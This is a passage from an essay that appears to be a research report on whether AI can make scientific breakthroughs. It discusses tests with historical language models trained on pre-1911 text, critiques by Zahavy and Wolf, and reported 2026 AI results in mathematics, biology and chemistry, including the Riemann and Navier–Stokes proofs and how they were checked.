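| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |

The last column is weaker evidence against leaks than it looks, because the models recall so little of even the earlier history they should know. If one in a hundred of the later events had leaked into GPT-1900's training text, and the model recalled those as well as it recalls earlier ones, it would be expected to answer fewer than one of its 1,246 questions about later events correctly. The test would probably miss such a leak. The questions also cover history in general, so they could miss a single leaked page about curved space, which could be enough to invalidate an Einstein test.

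Later text is hard to keep out of the training data. Old books can have modern introductions and footnotes, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Talkie's developers filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, yet the model still has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of their leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to series that the catalogue dates by their first volume. This mistake is especially troublesome for physics. The *Philosophical Magazine*, a leading British physics journal, began in 1798, so a 1920 volume that discussed relativity could be dated 1798.

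Teaching a historical model to answer questions brings in more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used a current AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge Talkie's answers during training, and an earlier version of Talkie began answering in listicles as a result. Luo and colleagues point out that GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern model had written. For TypewriterLM, they accepted an answer only if its words came from an old source text, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". This method is much stricter, but it teaches a model to repeat old sentences more than to reason.

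### Too little text, and too little of it in German

Historical models are weak mainly because there isn't much old text. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the modern model in the surprise test, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as Talkie had. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. There may be more text in other languages.

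The text also contains many errors, because computers had to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from ordinary scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

Questions on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, usually have four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. Luo and colleagues report scores of 23.9 percent for the basic version of GPT-1900, 27.9 percent for TypewriterLM and 35.6 percent for Talkie. A modern model with 4 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-1900 has, scored 51.6 percent.

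Old-fashioned language can't be the whole explanation. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930, which should favour historical models. The historical models did best when they only had to estimate how probable a given answer was, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write their own answers. A discoverer also has to produce an answer without being given options.

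An English-only model with a 1911 cut-off would also have missed much of the work that Einstein and Grossmann drew on for general relativity. Einstein published in German, and Ricci-Curbastro and Levi-Civita published their account of the mathematics in French. Riemann's lecture on curved spaces, however, had appeared in English in 1873.

### Help from people who know the answer

Testers can give away part of a discovery without meaning to. In the fuller design for the Einstein test, one suggested task for special relativity is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Einstein's theory predicted this effect in 1905, decades before experiments confirmed it, so a system given this task would already have part of the answer.

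Choosing which evidence to show a model also helps it, even when every item is genuine. If a physicist in 1900 had a list of a hundred unexplained observations, there would be 161,700 ways to pick three of them. Somebody who picks out the three that led to quantum theory supplies about 17 bits of information, more than half of the 27 bits needed to single out one theory among 100 million. Hla's prompts give GPT-1900 this kind of help. They also include some evidence from after the model's cut-off, because the most puzzling fact about the photoelectric effect, that brighter light doesn't give each electron more energy, dates from 1902.

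Testers can also help a system after it has produced its answers, by picking out the right one. If a program writes a thousand theories of gravity, a tester who knows general relativity can pick the one that resembles it, which nobody could have done in 1915. The fuller design ends the run as soon as the system commits to a wrong answer, so the system has to choose for itself.

But that rule is strict. A system with a 1911 cut-off might well propose something like Nordström's theory of gravity. The system would fail the test, even though it had done about as well as every physicist of the time except Einstein.

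Choosing general relativity as the target is a hint, because everyone involved knows that a solution exists and needs no new measurement. Einstein did not know this about the unified field theory, which he worked on for thirty years. Most problems in science today may or may not be solvable with existing data. A fairer set of tests would include problems that nobody could have solved at the time, to see whether the system recognised that it lacked the data.

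General relativity is also unusual in how much of it came from reasoning rather than experiment. A system that found it might be no better than a good graduate student at biology, where most of the work is experimental. To test scientific ability in general, testers would need many target discoveries, including some that depended on a lucky observation or a new instrument.

### What a pass or a failure would mean

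A clean pass would show that an AI can make a breakthrough without having read about it. It would also be good evidence for step 5 of the argument in at least one case, because it would show that the data available in 1911 were enough for a mind other than Einstein's. But it would not show that AI can find what people never would, since people did find general relativity. At most, it would show that the same system, had it existed in 1911, would have found the theory sooner than people did.

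Varying the cut-off date could also show how far ahead a more capable model is. Suppose one model needs texts up to 1914 to reach general relativity and a more capable one needs them only up to 1907. The second is then seven years ahead on this problem. Repeating the test for many discoveries and model sizes would show how the lead grows with capability. Step 3 depends on that relation, and the careers of human scientists can't be used to measure it above the human range. Levine and colleagues plan to measure something similar for forecasting, by comparing how well historical models of different sizes anticipate later events.

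Today's historical models struggle with school science, so their failures are almost no evidence about what a system far more capable than Einstein could do. Failure by a much better model would not be decisive either, since nearly all the physicists alive in 1911 failed the same test. The argument would be seriously weakened if models that reason as well as the best current systems failed repeatedly on many discoveries. But developers can't build such models from old text alone with present methods.

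### Whether more of the same ability would be enough

Some critics expect larger language models to fail these tests however much their other abilities improve. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the most detailed case in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He uses Einstein's description of discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction from them. He thinks language models can do the deduction but not the jump.

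Zahavy argues by elimination. *Induction* finds a general rule in many observations, but Einstein had only one known anomaly in Newton's theory, Mercury's orbit. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy suspects that it would have explained the orbit by adding an unseen planet, as astronomers did. *Deduction* draws conclusions from premises, so it can't supply the premises. That leaves *abduction*, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain something surprising.

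Zahavy argues that Einstein did this by imagining what a falling person would feel. A language model has only words, so it can't run that kind of simulation. Zahavy proposes using a *world model*, an AI system that simulates a physical environment in which a program can act. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, the program would have to be able to cut the cable of a simulated lift and observe the result.

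Zahavy concedes that an AI could have noticed that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He also thinks a current language model could plausibly derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, and could catch the mistake that delayed him. That derivation took Einstein about three years, so if Zahavy is right, even an AI that can't make the conceptual jump itself could save a physicist with a good idea a great deal of time.

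The concession about Maxwell also weakens the first part of his argument. A conflict between two successful theories can prompt a search for a better one even when both fit every measurement, and this is largely what happened with gravity after 1905. A system that looks for contradictions between theories doesn't need a large error in their predictions to begin such a search.

The claim about bodily experience is even weaker. Imagining a fall helped Einstein, but Dirac predicted antimatter in 1931 from an equation, with no sensation to imagine. A text-only system also has access to the fact behind the equivalence principle, that all bodies fall at the same rate, and to many descriptions of lifts. This doesn't prove that a language model could have had Einstein's idea, since following the idea is much easier than having it, but it does suggest that missing sensations are not the obstacle.

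Zahavy accepts that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a hidden rule from a few coloured grids, tests the logical part of abduction. OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 87.5 percent on the first version of the test in December 2024, using a very large amount of computing power. Inferring a rule for coloured squares falls far short of inventing a principle of physics, but Zahavy's phrase "structurally incapable" seems too strong for at least the logical part of abduction.

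Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, writes in *The Einstein AI model* that he was always a top student but discovered during his doctorate that he was a mediocre researcher. He could answer any question in the book but couldn't come up with new ones. He thinks current AI has the same weakness and will give us "yes-men on servers" that don't challenge accepted views. The usual tests don't reveal this weakness because they consist of hard questions with known answers.

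Wolf repeated the point in June 2025 with a comparison to the game of Go (Fortune, 2025). He said that playing Go brilliantly is impressive, but the equivalent of a scientific breakthrough would be inventing the game. Hassabis has used the same example.

The history of special relativity supports Wolf, since Lorentz and Poincaré were skilled at solving problems and lacked only the willingness to drop the ether. Wolf's own examples are less convincing. Einstein failed the entrance exam for the Zurich polytechnic at 16, when he was about two years younger than most candidates, but he did very well in mathematics and physics. Aristarchus had put the Sun at the centre some 1,800 years before Copernicus, so Copernicus did not defy everything written before him. In the Olympiad data, the contestants who were best at answering set questions were more likely to do outstanding research later, though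 most of them did not.

A program could easily generate heretical questions by adding "what if this is wrong?" to every sentence in a physics textbook. The hard part is knowing which of them is worth ten years' work, and Wolf doesn't explain why greater ability wouldn't help with that. He does say that developers now train models to be obedient assistants and could reward other behaviour. If so, the models' agreeableness comes from how companies train them, and it is weak evidence about what a more capable system could do.

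Testers could in principle use a historical model to separate these objections. If the model's training texts ended in 1906, they could give it three different levels of help with gravity.

| What the testers supply | What the model still has to do | What a failure would support |
|---|---|---|
| Only the texts | See that gravity needs a new theory, then find one | Wolf's objection or Zahavy's |
| The conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity | Find the equivalence principle and build a theory on it | Zahavy's objection |
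| The conflict, the equivalence principle and the mathematics of curved space | Find the field equations | Neither, since Zahavy expects current models to manage this |

If a model failed with only the texts but succeeded once it was told about the conflict, Wolf would be right about that model and Zahavy wrong. Hassabis's 1911 cut-off is a much weaker test of Zahavy's objection, because the training text would already include Einstein's jump to the equivalence principle.

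Wolf suggests another version, in which testers check whether a current system generates the right questions about a discovery made after its training ended. This would avoid using a weak model and having to clean a century of scanned newspapers. But researchers often discuss a result for years before they publish it, so parts of it may be in the training data. There would also be few discoveries to choose from. Wolf estimates that science has one or two paradigm shifts a year, so a model whose training ended a year ago could be tested on only one or two.

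## What AI systems have discovered so far

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the first problem "somewhat famous" and the second the most famous in mathematics.

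Results like these are much better evidence about discovery than Olympiad scores, because nobody had the answers in advance. But they differ greatly in how much people contributed and how well anyone has checked them.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets mathematicians trust some of the proofs before they understand them. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. But Lean shows only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to check that the statement correctly expresses the original problem.

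### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can *blow up*, meaning that the speed at some point becomes infinite within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for the solution to each.

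OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an internal system had found a blow-up. Smithsonian Magazine (2026) describes it as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they took about 88 hours and produced some 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

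OpenAI's staff started the agents after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. The rumours were a useful hint that the problems might be within reach. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already working on Navier–Stokes with Claude. Scientific American traces their approach to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and reports that on 15 August they used it to find a blow-up in the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

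In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, a blow-up with no outside force acting on the fluid. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), and as of late November nobody outside the team had checked it.

Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed in October that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result is therefore probably right, although the paper may not explain why.

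The Navier–Stokes result looks much like the multiple discoveries in Merton's lists, because two teams were close to solving the same problem at the same time. The agents solved a problem that people had set, and probably did so only somewhat earlier than others would have.

### The October results

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the papers to the internal model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it published papers on roughly 9 percent of them. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent.

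Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems. Leech and colleagues consider this number of repairs normal for mathematics at this level.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The table shows some of the best-known problems from both announcements.

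| Problem | Claimed answer | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately | True | OpenAI has published a Lean proof |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions: can one procedure tell whether any given equation has a solution in fractions? | No | The proof relies on two other new results, both unconfirmed in October |
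| Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction | True in every dimension | OpenAI has published the proof for others to check |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles | False | OpenAI has published a Lean proof, and three outside specialists are leading a review |
| Yang–Mills existence: are the equations behind much of particle physics mathematically sound? | Yes | Five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November, but OpenAI has not published the written proof |

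People had set all five problems, but some of the answers were unexpected. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and hundreds of papers rely on it. Inc. Russia reports that the model refuted it by finding a faster algorithm for counting a puzzle's solutions, and that two of the three reviewers had helped propose the hypothesis in 1999. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists another surprise, the model's answer to a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007. Most experts had expected the opposite answer. If these proofs hold up, the model did more than fill in the details of what mathematicians already believed.

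The Yang–Mills result is a good example of a discovery that came earlier than it otherwise would have. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten says that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the field could have completed this very complicated programme with more people as willing and able as Balaban, without anyone more able. Witten expects the other half of the Millennium problem, the mass gap, to take much longer because nobody has left comparable work to build on.

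### What was new in the Riemann proof

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, get rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many there are below any number *x*, and the Riemann Hypothesis, if true, would limit the error in that estimate to roughly √*x*. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function, whose inputs are points on a plane. The claim is that every point where the function equals zero lies on one vertical line, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions.

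That line is at ½ on the horizontal axis. If a zero were further to the right, at horizontal position *a*, the error in the estimated number of primes could be about *x*ᵃ. Mathematicians had checked trillions of zeros by computer and found all of them on the line, but there are infinitely many.

One of OpenAI's October papers proved that no zero lies to the right of 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the October result limits the error in the estimate of this count to about 10²¹. The full hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹², a billion times less.

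Alpöge and Claude started from an elegant proof of a similar hypothesis in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found the proof in the 1960s, using a counting trick. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can equal zero at no more than 1,000 points, so if it equals zero at every solution of some equation, that equation has at most 1,000 solutions.

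Now suppose the polynomial has a tenfold zero at each solution, as (*x* − 3)¹⁰ does at 3. Each solution then accounts for ten of the 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians call this repetition *multiplicity* and usually detect it by differentiating the polynomial. There is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so this method does not carry over to ordinary primes.

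The proof gets around this with *theta lifts*, a known operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi quotes Alpöge's note, which describes a long chain of theta lifts, each imitating one more degree of multiplicity. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for primes up to *X*, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

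According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), these chains and several other tools of modern number theory produce one difficult estimate, a limit on a sum over primes. Better-understood methods then show that the estimate rules out any zero off the line.

Alpöge chose the approach. He had a simplified version of the problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he directed Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him and that he is not an expert in some of what it worked out. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, to 16 November. OpenAI's AI may therefore have helped Claude prove the Riemann Hypothesis within six weeks.

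The proof is unusually well checked. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Members stated the hypothesis in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several independent proof checkers then accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own checks at the University of Waterloo also found no errors.

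It is less clear whether the proof is a breakthrough in this report's sense. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. From what people understand so far, the proof looks more like a new connection, because Stepanov's argument and theta lifts already existed. But using a chain of lifts in place of multiplicity seems to be new, and if it solves other problems, mathematicians may come to regard it as a concept in its own right.

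Alpöge thinks the hypothesis "should be easy" and expects someone to find a simpler approach that makes most of his argument unnecessary. If he is right, mathematicians went 167 years without finding one idea that they were capable of understanding.

### Would people have found these proofs, and can they understand them?

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced Alessandro Masullo's unfinished proof of the same hypothesis. It was more than 900 pages long, and Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a newspaper report in which Brian Conrad, Masullo's former supervisor, calls the proof credible and says it has no major gaps. Masullo says it is not ready to submit.

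Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago who writes as Persiflage, is more doubtful in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026). He had heard rumours of very ambitious claims by Masullo as early as 2017. If Masullo's proof works, AI may have brought the discovery forward by only months; otherwise, nobody knows how long people would have needed.

Some of the new proofs are very hard for people to follow. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, read the model's proof on the night of its release. In messages that Aaronson published, she calls the paper "horribly written" and says it uses a strange new code, a way of storing information so that a few spot checks reveal errors. The code is unlike any that researchers had tried, and she compares it to the work of aliens. The code is probably the best example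 so far of an AI system inventing a mathematical object to solve a famous problem, although she suspects a more natural proof exists.

The Riemann proof was originally about 17 million lines of Lean. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to write a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that a reported 250,000-page written version was a joke by Alpöge. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, and it was not a sign that the proof was too deep for humans to understand.

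Even so, understanding will take time. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 statements that it does not fully prove. The five physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills result likewise say they do not claim to fully understand the written proof.

Schwarzschild could use general relativity within weeks because Einstein had explained it in his papers. Claude and OpenAI's models have so far produced proofs much faster than explanations of them. Conrad called it outrageous that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari disagrees, because a proof that nobody understands can still be studied. These proofs are not yet as far beyond human understanding as general relativity is beyond a chimpanzee's, since specialists can already follow parts of them and AI can help simplify the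 rest.

### Biology and chemistry

In the natural sciences, no program can certify an answer as Lean does, so researchers have to check answers by experiment. The best-confirmed success is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had spent about fifty years trying to predict that shape from the order of the amino acids.

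In CASP, a contest held every two years, entrants use protein sequences to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, independent assessors judged AlphaFold 2's predictions to be about as accurate as the measurements for roughly two thirds of the proteins. The system solved a problem that people had set, and it learned from about 170,000 shapes that they had already measured. It did not provide a new principle to explain why proteins fold as they do.

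In 2025, a team at Imperial College London tested Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, on the more open question of how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. The team had already found the answer through experiments but had not published it. The system's first suggestion was the correct one, that the DNA travels in shells that take their tails from different viruses. However, the team had given the system an earlier paper of theirs, which described how the shells take tails from viruses, so the system had to make a smaller step than it first seemed.

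In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. It is similarly hard to tell how much Claude contributed, because a research group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The enzymes could be an important discovery either way, but outsiders would need to see exactly what the group supplied to judge Claude's part in it.

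### Research without a set answer

Most research starts with a question less precise than the Riemann Hypothesis, and part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this kind of research.

In one study, AI agents worked on research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents apparently had difficulty with research judgment rather than engineering.

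Mathematics may be unusually favourable to AI in this respect. If a model produces a thousand wrong proofs, Lean will reject them all with little computation. No program can filter out uninteresting experiments in the same way, so the model or a person has to judge which ones are worth doing. Wolf's objection that current systems answer questions well but don't ask good new ones therefore still applies despite the results in mathematics, though it is harder to defend for problems that people have already stated.

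### More discoveries, or a different kind?

Comparing people cannot settle whether greater ability brings different kinds of discovery. People also differ in schooling and wealth, an early prize can get a scientist a better laboratory, and no one is above the human range. Comparing successive AI systems avoids some of these difficulties, because a developer can give an old model and a new one the same problems, tools and budget, and repeat the test many times.

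Such a test could also give "a different kind" a clear meaning. Suppose a new model solves a problem in one attempt out of 10, and an old one in one attempt out of 1,000. If the old model makes 1,000 attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of solving the problem at least once. The new model needs far fewer attempts, but the old one can reach the same discovery. If the old model still failed after a million attempts, the new one would probably have some ability that more attempts cannot replace. Its training data might also have included a useful method, so testers would have to check for that.

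The closest thing to such a comparison is a test that Epoch AI, a research institute, ran in September 2026. It gave four models 68 open problems of the kind Erdős was known for, with a fixed budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other three solved none. Including attempts outside the fixed-budget run, the total was reportedly five.

Two solutions are too few to show much. If each solution were equally likely to come from any of the four models, both would come from the same model a quarter of the time, and from Astra one time in 16. The result suggests that Astra is better, but does not show whether Astra found anything that an older model could not have found with a larger budget.

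OpenAI's results look like much stronger evidence of rapid improvement, but its success rates seem to depend heavily on which problems the company chooses. *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026) passed on a rumour in August that the company had solved ten of about 500 problems it tried, a rate of 2 percent. For the October release the rate was about 9 percent, and *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company describing its internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". But Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 percent, so if the choice of problems made little difference, the model must have got much worse.

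The dates can also be misleading. OpenAI went from one famous proof in September to 372 results in October with the same internal model, so most of that increase came from trying more problems. The amount of computing differed too. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average October result took 1 million to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion, at least 6,500 times as many.

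The Riemann proof is even harder to compare with earlier results, because it came from another company's model and an expert guided the work. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compares Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Anthropic could separate their contributions by giving an older version of Claude the same simplified problem and advice, and seeing how far it gets.

So far, AI systems have mostly made familiar kinds of discovery, though increasingly difficult ones. People posed nearly all the questions, and the answers that anyone understands rely largely on existing methods. The best signs of a new kind of discovery are the new code in the Unique Games proof and the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof, but mathematicians have had only weeks to study them. Today's limits also may not last. In October 2026 Tao suggested that AI might help to prove the Riemann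 Hypothesis in about 2050, and Alpöge released his proof 35 days later.

OpenAI's failures could be more informative than its successes. The company published no results for about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems its model tried. If OpenAI released the list of those problems and ran its next model on them with the same budget, mathematicians could examine the newly solved ones. They could then give the old model a thousand times the budget and see which of the newly solved problems it still could not solve.
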